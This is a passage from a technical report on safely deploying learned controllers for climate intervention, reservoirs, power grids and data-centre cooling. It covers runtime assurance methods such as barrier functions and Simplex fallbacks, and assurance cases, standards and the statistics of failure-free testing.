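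Even the relationship between injection and cooling is hard to emulate. Larger injections tend to form larger droplets, which fall out sooner and reflect less light per tonne. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024), a study of what happens if deployment starts later, uses an emulator based on

cooling = F(t) · G(u) · u

where G(u) is the thickness of the aerosol layer per tonne injected and F(t) is the cooling that a given thickness produces in year t. Because G itself depends on u, the study finds the injection needed by repeated calculation. The emulator is designed to be accurate only for one emissions scenario, and only while the study's own control strategy holds the global temperature constant. That is enough to estimate the injections for one additional start date. It would not be enough for training a program that tries out new strategies.

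### How an optimiser exploits an emulator's errors

An optimiser searches for the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose plans for which the emulator's predictions are too favourable. This happens even if the optimiser has no representation of the emulator's error.

Suppose there are two injection sites. For small amounts, each million tonnes a year cools the planet by 0.10 °C at site A and 0.09 °C at site B. In the full climate model, every additional million tonnes at a site makes all the injections there 3 per cent less effective. The emulator was trained only on small injections and assumes that the cooling rises in proportion. With 12 million tonnes to place, the two plans compare as follows:

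| Plan | Cooling in the emulator | Cooling in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 million tonnes at A | 1.20 °C | 0.77 °C |
| 6 million tonnes at each site | 1.14 °C | 0.93 °C |

The optimiser chooses the first plan, which is worse. The emulator's error is also larger for that plan, because the plan is further from the training data.

Random errors cause a similar problem. Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the emulator's predictions for them have independent errors, typically of 0.1 °C. The best-looking plan will appear about 0.32 °C better than it is. Comparing more plans increases this overestimate, so an emulator accurate enough for ordinary predictions may not be accurate enough for an optimiser.

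Researchers can reduce the problem by running the chosen plan in the full climate model, adding the result to the training data and repeating the search. They can also train several emulators and penalise plans on which the emulators disagree, though this fails if they all share the same error. In the two-site example, a feedback algorithm would detect the missing cooling and increase the injection, but it would not detect disrupted rainfall or ozone damage unless it also received rainfall and ozone measurements.

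The same risk applies to reservoirs and power grids whenever developers train a controller in a simulator, but engineers can first try the controller on a small part of the real equipment. They have no small copy of the Earth's climate to test on, and a full-scale trial would affect every country.

### Who sets the target

People have to choose the target temperature for an aerosol injection algorithm, because no algorithm can determine what it should be. A government that wants to keep its Arctic ports free of ice may prefer a higher target than a government whose islands are close to sea level. People must also decide how much weight to give to rainfall, which regions bear the side effects, and who may change the target later. Ending a programme is also a political decision. The aerosol droplets fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so if a country or coalition suddenly ended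 a large programme, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or so.

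## Limiting what a learned controller can do

A controller for a reservoir, a grid or a cooling plant must keep the equipment within its limits, such as the level at which a dam overflows, whatever target people choose. Reinforcement learning does not enforce such limits by itself. Engineers can add runtime assurance, a checked mechanism that overrides a learned controller's action when that action would break a limit. Several methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only under conditions that real equipment does not always meet.

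### Why a penalty does not guarantee a limit

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit:

r = savings − w · violation

Training maximises the average total of r, and a violation only reduces that total. As with the reservoir penalties in the previous section, the controller will therefore risk a violation whenever the expected saving is large enough.

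Choosing a good value for w is hard. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) explains that a small weight leaves persistent violations, while a very large one makes the program too cautious and restricts its exploration. Even a well-chosen weight gives little protection in conditions missing from the training data, because the network's estimate of the penalty may be wrong there. The program also learns about penalties by committing violations, which are harmless in a simulator but not on a live grid.

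*RL2* (2024) compares three sets of penalties for the same learning method on simulated local grids. All three produced operating costs close to the best possible. But under one of them, the program did poorly at keeping voltages within limits and violated them more often as training went on, which a developer who looked only at cost would have missed.

### Constrained training

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the limit from the reward. It looks for the policy that

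maximises E[total reward], subject to E[total violation] ≤ d

where d is the amount of violation the designers will tolerate. A common algorithm still uses a penalty weight but adjusts it automatically, raising it while violations exceed d and lowering it when they fall below. The designers no longer have to guess the weight.

The symbol E stands for an average, however, so the constraint does not rule out a rare disaster. If d allows one hour of flooding a year, a policy that floods the valley for 100 hours in one simulated year and not at all in the other 99 still satisfies it. The average also covers only the conditions in training.

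Including safety in the training objective can still help a lot. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) tested a program trained this way on a simulated grid. Without intervention, the monthly share of voltage violations ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent. The program brought it below 0.5 per cent in every month, but not to zero.

### Correcting an action before it reaches the equipment

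Other methods check each action just before the equipment carries it out. One is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one:

a_safe = the permitted action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

For example, two pumps might share a power limit of 100 kW. If the learned controller proposes 70 kW for one and 50 kW for the other, projection cuts both by 10 kW, to 60 and 40, which keeps the settings close to the original proposal.

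Projection often puts the action exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, where a small error can push it outside. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, suggests projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary. In the survey's own benchmark tests, replacing a forbidden action with one already known to be safe worked better than projection. It also worked better than masking, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the controller chooses.

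*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) applies such a safety layer to a simulated microgrid, a small grid that must keep enough charge in its batteries to keep running if it is cut off from the main grid. With the layer active in both training and use, the largest violation was about 0.00000006, caused by rounding in the software that calculates the correction. The other two versions had violations of up to 0.40 and 0.67.

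Some researchers hope that a controller trained with such a filter will no longer need it after training. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports policies that act safely without one. In the microgrid study, training with the layer improved the controller, but it met every limit only with the layer still active. Infrastructure operators would have little reason to switch the layer off.

A shield uses a model of the equipment to predict the result of each proposed action, and rejects any action predicted to break a limit. Several of the strongest grid-switching programs described earlier tested their proposals in a simulator this way. A shield that looks only one step ahead can still approve a series of actions that leads to a state where no action is safe.

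### Barrier functions and a worked reservoir limit

A barrier function deals with this problem by limiting how quickly the controller may use up its safety margin. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a reservoir with a capacity of 100 units, h can be the room left, 100 − storage. At every step, the controller must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − g) · h(now), with 0 < g ≤ 1

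The number g is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step can use. After k steps, at least (1 − g)ᵏ of the original margin is left, so the margin cannot become negative.

Suppose that storage is 90, the forecast inflow for the next step is 12 with an error of up to 5, and g is 0.5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The room left is 10, and at least half of it must remain, so storage may rise to 95 at most.
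2. In the worst case, the inflow is 12 + 5 = 17.
3. The release must therefore satisfy 90 + 17 − release ≤ 95, which means a release of at least 12.
4. The learned controller proposes 8, and the filter raises this to 12, the smallest change that meets the condition.

The choice of g determines how early the filter steps in.

| g | Room that must remain | Smallest permitted release |
|---|---|---|
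| 0.25 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |

With g at 1, the filter would have accepted the proposed release of 8. Storage could then reach 99, and the next step might need a sudden release of 16. With g at 0.5, if the heavy inflow continues, the required release rises more gradually, from 12 to 14.5 to 15.75, and approaches 17.

Now suppose the outlet can pass only 10. Worst-case storage is 97 after one step, which leaves room for 3 instead of the required 5, so the condition fails. One step later, worst-case storage is 104 and the reservoir overflows. No release chosen now can rule that out, so action had to begin earlier.

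To find out how much earlier, note that worst-case inflow exceeds the largest release by 7 units a step. A storm that lasts n steps therefore needs 7n units of room at the start. Before a three-step storm, storage has to be at 79 or below. A better barrier function for this dam is

h = 100 − storage − 7n

where n is the number of storm steps still to come. With storage at 90 and two steps left, h is −4, so the filter would detect the coming overflow while the reservoir still had room for 10.

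The definition in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every state in the safe region to have at least one available action that meets the condition, which excludes the first function for this dam. Engineers have to prove that this requirement holds for their own equipment, and the proof is usually harder than running the filter afterwards.

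Many barrier functions are designed for a controller that acts continuously, but a computer acts at intervals. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) shows that this mismatch can cause the system to exceed its limits or the controller to chatter, switching its command back and forth. On a floodgate, chattering would wear out the motor. The reservoir calculation avoids the mismatch because it works in steps, though it checks the water level only at the end of each step.

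### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged while they are safe, and takes control away from it when they might not be. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers can verify the simpler controller and the decision module without having to verify the neural network.

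The simple controller can be much worse than the learned one at the ordinary job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. For the reservoir, the equivalent could be a rule that opens the outlet fully.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an overflow. With an outlet that passes 10 and a three-step storm on the way, it must switch before storage exceeds 79. If it waits until 90, even a fully open outlet cannot prevent the overflow. If it switches at 60 to be safe, the dam loses water that the learned controller could have kept for the summer. The module can choose the moment by calculating all the states that the equipment could reach from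 the current one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that do this in real time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional Simplex design the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. In their version, when the neural network proposes an unsafe action, the system can retrain the network and return control to it. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. For a grid, the rule for switching back needs as much care as the rule for switching away, because the retrained network is no longer the one that engineers tested.

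In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the fallback controller with checks during operation. This allows a more capable fallback, even a second neural network, but safety then depends on the checks and the model they rely on. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

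### What a limit costs in performance

A trusted controller can also serve as a yardstick. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, did this for pumps that fill rooftop water tanks. Pumping when electricity is cheap and clean saves money and carbon, but the tank must hold enough water for a fire. Their method measures risk from how far the water level is from its target and how much power the pumps draw. At every hour it requires

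total risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × total risk under the trusted controller

where λ is the extra risk that the owner accepts.

The obvious way to apply this rule can leave the learned controller with no permitted action. Suppose the learned controller has used up its allowance and the tank is well below its target level. The trusted controller would have kept the tank near the target, so its risk in the next hour would be close to zero. The learned controller's risk will be higher whatever it does, which breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues therefore hold back part of the allowance, in proportion to the square of the difference between the actual water level and the level the trusted controller would have produced. They prove that this always leaves at least one permitted action.

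They tested the method in a simulation of 20 buildings over a year. The demand data came from real university buildings, multiplied by ten to represent high-rises. They repeated the test with large random changes in demand to represent unfamiliar conditions. In the table, a higher risk score is worse, and energy costs are for ordinary demand.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk score, ordinary demand | Worst risk score, unfamiliar demand |
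|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned, no limit | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned, constrained training | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned, with λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned, with λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The unlimited controller cut the energy cost by 16 per cent. With λ at 0.4, the saving was 6 per cent, so the stricter limit removed about 60 per cent of the possible saving. Constrained training saved more but often broke the risk limit, whereas Yang and colleagues' method never did.

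This guarantee is relative to the trusted controller, so the tank may still hold too little water for a fire. In unfamiliar conditions, the risk score with λ at 0.4 rose from 2.76 to 4.36 without breaking the rule, because the trusted controller also did worse. Another conventional controller, which had an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand, scored 1.14 in ordinary conditions at almost the same cost as the trusted one. An owner who wants a safer tank may therefore gain more from a better trusted controller than from a stricter λ.

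### Where the guarantees fail

All these guarantees rest on some or all of five assumptions, and each can fail on real infrastructure.

Guarantees about a controller's actions depend on a correct model of the equipment. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) guarantees that a controller's actions satisfy the voltage limits of a local grid, but only under a linear approximation of the power-flow equations, which are nonlinear. An action that sits exactly on a limit in the approximation can therefore push the real voltage past it. The voltage can also violate a limit if the operator's records show a switch as closed when it is open.

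**Disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.** The reservoir filter allowed for an inflow of up to 17 units. If 25 units arrive, a release of 12 takes storage to 103 and the dam overflows. Rain forecasts can be too low, as both of ECMWF's ensembles were for Storm Hans. Engineers can assume a larger error, but a filter that allows for an inflow of 25 would require a release of 20. If only the forecast 12 units arrived, the reservoir would lose 8 units of stored water unnecessarily.

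A filter that keeps water temperature within a limit depends on accurate sensors. If a sensor reads 1 °C too low, the filter will let the water become 1 °C too warm and record no violation. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found that temperature sensors in a building's cooling plant had drifted. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe, but the two readings differed until somebody recalibrated the sensors.

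**The equipment must be powerful enough to stay within the limit.** The outlet that passes only 10 units does not meet this requirement. Cooling plants can have the same problem on hot afternoons, when Luo and colleagues found the machines running close to maximum capacity. Dirt and mineral deposits also reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, so a chiller that was powerful enough when engineers tested the filter may not be later.

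**The fallback is safe from the current state.** Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on a small simulated grid after the loss of a line. The shield rejected any action that it predicted would load a line above 98 per cent of its rating, and did nothing instead. But if the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The results were averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps:

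| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned program alone | 50 | 121% | None |
| Learned program with shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Two-level program with shield | 200 | 85% | Fewer than 1 |

The shield helped the grid survive three times as long, but the average peak was still well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. The shield used the simulator itself as its model, so it missed the limit even with the best possible predictions.

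It is less certain that the two-level program, which sets broad switching goals before choosing actions, succeeds. The preprint still contains placeholder text for its figures. On a larger grid without the added outage, the learned program alone and the full system both survived all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loading.

### From Google's data centres to other buildings

Data-centre cooling is the best-known field test of learned control. In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced a program that recommended cooling settings to staff. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the program cut cooling energy use by around 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the claim because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce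 it.

Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so by 2018 the program was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The program discarded actions with uncertain predictions, checked the rest against a list of limits, and sent the best action that passed to the data centre, where a local control system checked it against its own limits. If the program broke a limit, the local system switched automatically to a neutral state. Staff could end the program's control at any time and return to the ordinary on-site rules.

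This design combines a filter with a Simplex arrangement. Google also kept the program within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. They measured the savings against past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for some of the improvement. They give no figures for how often the safety mechanisms intervened.

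Researchers disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source, because it may have been predictive control, which uses a model to plan ahead. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, say their reinforcement-learning program used a similar core algorithm. That algorithm predicts the effect of each action and then searches for the best one, so it has features of both reinforcement learning and predictive control.

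The team tested the method at two commercial sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned program and Trane's rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months. The team compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling, and left out the first two hours after each handover. The program used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's earlier figures, because both controllers faced nearly the same conditions. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the gain over an average plant might be larger.

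The program had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on actions, because it knows an action before it takes it. For the sensor readings, it relied on several neural networks trained on the plant's data. It discarded an action unless

average prediction + α · (disagreement between the networks) ≤ limit

where α sets the safety margin. This protects the building only if the predictions are good. Early versions often ignored the proposed action altogether, because the old rules had rarely varied their settings and the networks had learned to predict without them. A filter that uses such a network expects the same result from every action. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as cooling experts expected.

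In the trials, the learned program met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some violations happened because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The building managers had never had to write their limits as exact formulas before, and some combinations of limits ruled out every possible action. When the program had no safe action, it handed control back to the existing rules.

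Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program that learned from existing records instead of experimenting on the equipment. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, they report that it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 per cent without violating safety or operating limits. About twelve weeks of operation is long enough to measure savings but too short to learn much about rare failures.

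*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) describes a less successful test, on home energy systems. The team built four copies of a house's electrical installation with real batteries and solar panels, and used heaters to imitate household appliances and a charging car. One method was a reinforcement-learning program that trained on the live equipment behind a projection layer, which was supposed to keep the system within its limits even during training. The program exceeded the limit on grid power by a total of 593.9 watt-hours, compared with 27.1 for a decision tree trained in simulation. Its costs were also 25.5 per cent higher than those of the other methods, which included simple rules. The program was still learning, so its costs might have fallen later. Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the projection layer needs an accurate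 formula for the limits and remains prone to error.

Most research on learned cooling control still takes place in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that correcting a controller's actions before they are applied reduces overheating much more than penalties do, but that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

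*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a path from simulation to a working data centre. Developers would first train the controller and build its safety limits in simulation, then test both with real control hardware. Next, the controller would run in shadow mode, receiving live sensor data while the software records its decisions without carrying them out. Finally, it would control a less critical part of the data centre under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal bad sensor data and strange decisions at no risk, but not how the plant would respond to the new controller, because the old one is still running it. The physical test of the safety limits therefore begins only in the last stage.

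## The evidence needed to call a system safe

Somebody has to decide whether the results of trials in simulators, in shadow mode and on live equipment justify letting a learned system influence a dam or a power grid. In industries such as railways and nuclear power, engineers justify such a decision with an assurance case, also known as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Test results alone are not an assurance case, because they leave readers to work out whether the tests cover the dangers that matter.

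### An assurance case for dam releases

Suppose that every morning a learned model recommends how much water a dam should release, and an operator decides whether to follow the advice. The table outlines an assurance case for this dam.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Following the model's advice makes a flood in the town below no more likely than following the existing rule curve |
| Operating conditions | November to March; all water-level gauges working; forecast rain within the range of the training data and simulated storms; a trained operator on duty |
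| Hazards | Advice to release too little before a storm; advice to release so much that the river floods; a wrong water level; an operator who accepts bad advice |
| Evidence | Replays of 40 past winters, with the ten largest floods kept out of training; 10,000 simulated storms; two winters of advice that nobody followed; exercises in which operators received deliberately bad advice |
| Remaining doubts | Storms worse than any on record; a warmer climate; operators who check less carefully after years of good advice |

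The argument connects these parts. To address the danger of releasing too little water, it might begin with the ten withheld floods, in all of which the model's advice left at least as much room in the reservoir as the rule curve did. The simulated storms extend this result to heavier rain. If the forecast is for heavier rain than in those storms, the operating conditions no longer hold, and the operator returns to the rule curve.

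A reviewer can then challenge each step, for example by asking how the operator will know that a forecast is out of range. The reviewer can also object that ten floods without a failure are weak evidence, because a model that fails in one flood out of four still has about a 6 per cent chance of producing that record.

The owner could make the claim easier to support by limiting the operating conditions to ordinary winter days, but the model would then be no help in a storm.

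### If the same model moves the gates

If an engineer connects the model directly to the gates, the dam loses the operator's check. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. Even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it accepts no failure rate lower than one in 100. The designers of the Maeslant barrier assumed one in 1,000, ten times lower than HSE's limit.

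Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in one storm out of 100, and the operator catches nine out of ten of these errors. Bad advice then leads to a dangerous release in one storm out of 1,000. Without the operator, the rate rises to one in 100, and the owner needs a model that is ten times more reliable, or another form of protection, to make the system as safe as before. The operator may catch fewer than nine in ten errors, because HSE's figure assumes a well-designed system and a bad recommendation may come with no alarm.

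Direct control also adds hazards. A command can arrive late or twice, the network can fail while a gate is half open, and an attacker who takes over the model can move the gate. The evidence must therefore cover the motors, cables and control software as well as the quality of the advice. A program must now detect an unusual forecast and switch back to the rule curve. The case must also show that an override like the one described in the previous section will stop a bad command in time.

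An advisory system may still need formal safety evidence. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard can cover decision-support tools whose errors affect safety (IEC, 2022).

### Functional safety and integrity levels

That standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and computer-based safety systems. Engineers apply it to one safety function at a time. In one of the IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The safety integrity of this function is the probability that it works when needed, under the stated conditions.

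Engineers decide how high that probability must be by estimating the risk without the function and comparing it with the risk that society tolerates. Suppose that, without the function, an accident would kill one person about every ten years. A function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would make the accident happen about once every 800 years, though it would be just as severe.

The standard has four safety integrity levels. The limits below follow a table from the software company itemis.

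| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

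The middle column is for functions needed no more than about once a year. A risk reduction of 80 falls in level 1.

These probabilities apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Systematic failures have a fixed cause, such as a software bug or a missing requirement, and recur until somebody corrects it. As itemis explains, probabilities are not a meaningful way to assess systematic failures, so the standard adds requirements for how engineers develop the system.

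The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44 per cent of them to the specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and 6 per cent to installation. Almost two-thirds of the failures were therefore already present when the systems went into service. Another 20 per cent came from later changes, and the rest from operation and maintenance.

### Why learned components fit badly

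A neural network's errors are mostly systematic, because the same input and weights normally give the same wrong answer. Engineers usually guard against systematic faults by starting from a written specification and following it through the design, code and tests. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) point out in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that machine learning typically replaces a detailed specification with a representative set of data. Reviewers therefore have no written rules to compare with the program, unlike the reviewers of the Maeslant barrier's program.

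*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that offers guidance rather than requirements. It explains that engineers can show a model to be compatible with functional safety when a known scientific relationship links the model's inputs to its outputs, but that this is much harder when no such relationship is known and the model is opaque.

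According to the report, more data can make a model worse in rare conditions because common cases come to dominate its training. Training a reservoir model on five more dry winters might improve its average score but make its flood forecasts less accurate. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also drifts from what engineers tested.

TR 5469 covers learned components inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools for designing safety functions. For a dam or a grid, conventional protection around a learned controller is the easiest arrangement to justify. Engineers can apply IEC 61508 to the protection and claim little reliability for the controller. HSE does not allow them to claim a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a control system outside the safety functions, so the protection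 must provide any further risk reduction needed.

Standards bodies are now writing requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification and the successor to TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, says that Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

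IEC 61508 is also being revised, though the second edition, from 2010, remains in force. The draft scope of the third edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts software into three technology classes according to how far existing safety standards can deal with it. Part 1 of the draft applies to class I on its own and to class II only together with TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms, but integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a computer as integrity level 2 even if the neural network running on it has no integrity level.

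The final text of the software part of IEC 61508 reached the approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to IEC's status page for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. *Standards Development*, from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. In the meantime, engineers who work to IEC 61508 have guidance on learned components but no agreed requirements.

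### The AMLAS method

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with standard patterns for the argument. The process has six stages, illustrated here with a model that forecasts inflow to a reservoir:

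1. The team works out what the whole dam needs from the model, such as a day's warning of a dangerous inflow.
2. It turns this need into measurable requirements. For example, the model may underestimate inflow by more than 20 per cent in no more than one storm out of 100, even with one rain gauge missing.
3. It collects data and argues that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
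4. It trains the model and records the reasons for its design choices.
5. It tests the model on data that the developers have not used.
6. It installs the model in the wider system and checks that the requirements still hold there.

The third stage of AMLAS, which requires the team to justify its data, is the hardest for flood protection. The justification should reveal a shortage of large floods in the data, but AMLAS cannot supply the missing data. A simulator may help, but the team then has to justify the simulator too.

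AMLAS is a published method, not an international standard. Version 1 appeared in February 2021, and Paterson and colleagues have since described it in a peer-reviewed journal, using an object detector for a self-driving car as a worked example. They report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace, so a dam owner would have to adapt examples from other industries.

### How many clean trials are enough

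Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A storm barrier that closes once a decade would take 30,000 years to reach that number.

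Under the same rule, meeting the upper limit on failures for integrity level 1 takes 30 failure-free demands, and level 4 takes 30,000. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years.

A single failure during testing raises the number of demands needed to show a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 from about 3,000 to 4,700. Even a good system can easily fail once. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. Even at a true rate of one in 10,000, it would have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

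Independent trials are also hard to obtain. A reservoir model that makes 3,000 hourly decisions during ten storms has been tested in closer to ten independent trials than 3,000, because decisions within a storm share the same forecast and water level.

The data-centre cooling trial by Zhan and colleagues ran for 2,000 hours without violating a limit. Even if every hour counted as an independent test, the result would be compatible with violations in up to one in every 670 hours, or about 13 hours a year.

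### What can replace a long record

Simulation can provide 3,000 storms in a day, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulator. Suppose the controller for a dam's gate handles three million simulated storms without a failure. The calculated upper limit on its failure rate is then one in a million storms. If floating trees jam the real gate in one storm out of 200, and the simulator has no trees, the true failure rate is at least one in 200. Running more simulated storms would not reveal this, so engineers also need evidence that the simulator includes the ways the real dam can fail.

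Adding independent protection is a more reliable way to reduce the testing needed. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous decision in one storm out of 100, and a separate float switch that opens the outlet fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If their failures are independent, both fail in one storm out of 10,000. Engineers can support each figure with 300 trials without a failure, whereas testing the two together would take 30,000. They can also test the float switch every day without waiting for a flood.

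Multiplying the failure rates of the control and protection systems underestimates the risk if the two share a weakness. If both rely on one water-level gauge that gives a dangerously wrong reading in one storm out of 1,000, the combined failure rate rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the rate found by multiplying. HSE therefore asks for protection that is sufficiently independent of the control system, and tells designers to consider shared sensors, power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff.

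A learned controller can also reduce the benefit of protection by triggering it too often. If the protection fails once in 1,000 demands and the controller needs it once a year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If the controller saves water by running close to the limit and triggers the protection every week, an accident happens about once in 20 years. Testing the protection alone would not detect this change, so engineers also need to record how often the controller triggers it.

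Restricting a program's authority limits the damage from an error but does not make errors rarer. Suppose the river below the dam can carry an extra 100 cubic metres a second, and the program may change the release by no more than 10 cubic metres a second each day. A faulty program would need more than ten days to flood the valley, which gives staff time to notice. But the restriction does not protect against releasing too little. If a storm requires an extra 60 cubic metres a second tomorrow, the program cannot release that much, so somebody else must have the authority to act.

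### Testing in stages

Staged tests let engineers find faults where they do the least harm. Engineers could test a gate controller in much the same stages as those proposed for data-centre cooling in the previous section, starting with stored records.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The model runs on stored records | Poor accuracy and gaps in the data | Effects of the model's own decisions |
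| Simulator | The model runs a simulated dam | Bad decisions that build up over weeks | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The model sends commands to real control equipment connected to a simulated river | Late commands, misread signals and faulty restarts | Debris, wear and faulty gauges at the site |
| Shadow running | The model receives live data but controls nothing | Missing data and strange decisions | How the dam would respond |
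| Limited authority | The model moves one gate within a narrow range while staff watch | The response of the real equipment | Rare storms and full authority |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar order. They suggest simple tests on dedicated equipment first, because engineers can repeat them quickly, and more realistic tests later, including hardware in the loop. They say the system should enter production only after sufficient testing elsewhere, but not how much testing is sufficient.

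The owner therefore has to set a pass mark before each stage. Otherwise, people will be tempted to explain away each failure as a fault in the test. For shadow running, the pass mark might be that experienced operators judge none of the system's recommendations dangerous over two wet seasons with at least five major storms. If the winters are dry, the stage should last longer.

### Drift, retraining and attacks

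Approval applies to a particular model in particular conditions, and both can change. Drift is a loss of accuracy as live data become less like the training data, for example because new housing makes rain run off the land faster.

Suppose a model's forecasts of storm inflow are typically off by 10 per cent, and are too high as often as too low. Over 25 independent storms, the average error should usually stay within 4 per cent of zero. An average of −6 per cent would be strong evidence that the model has begun to predict too little water. But it may take two years for 25 storms to occur. A daily check on whether rain, snow and soil moisture are within the range of the training data gives an earlier warning, though it cannot show whether the forecast is wrong.

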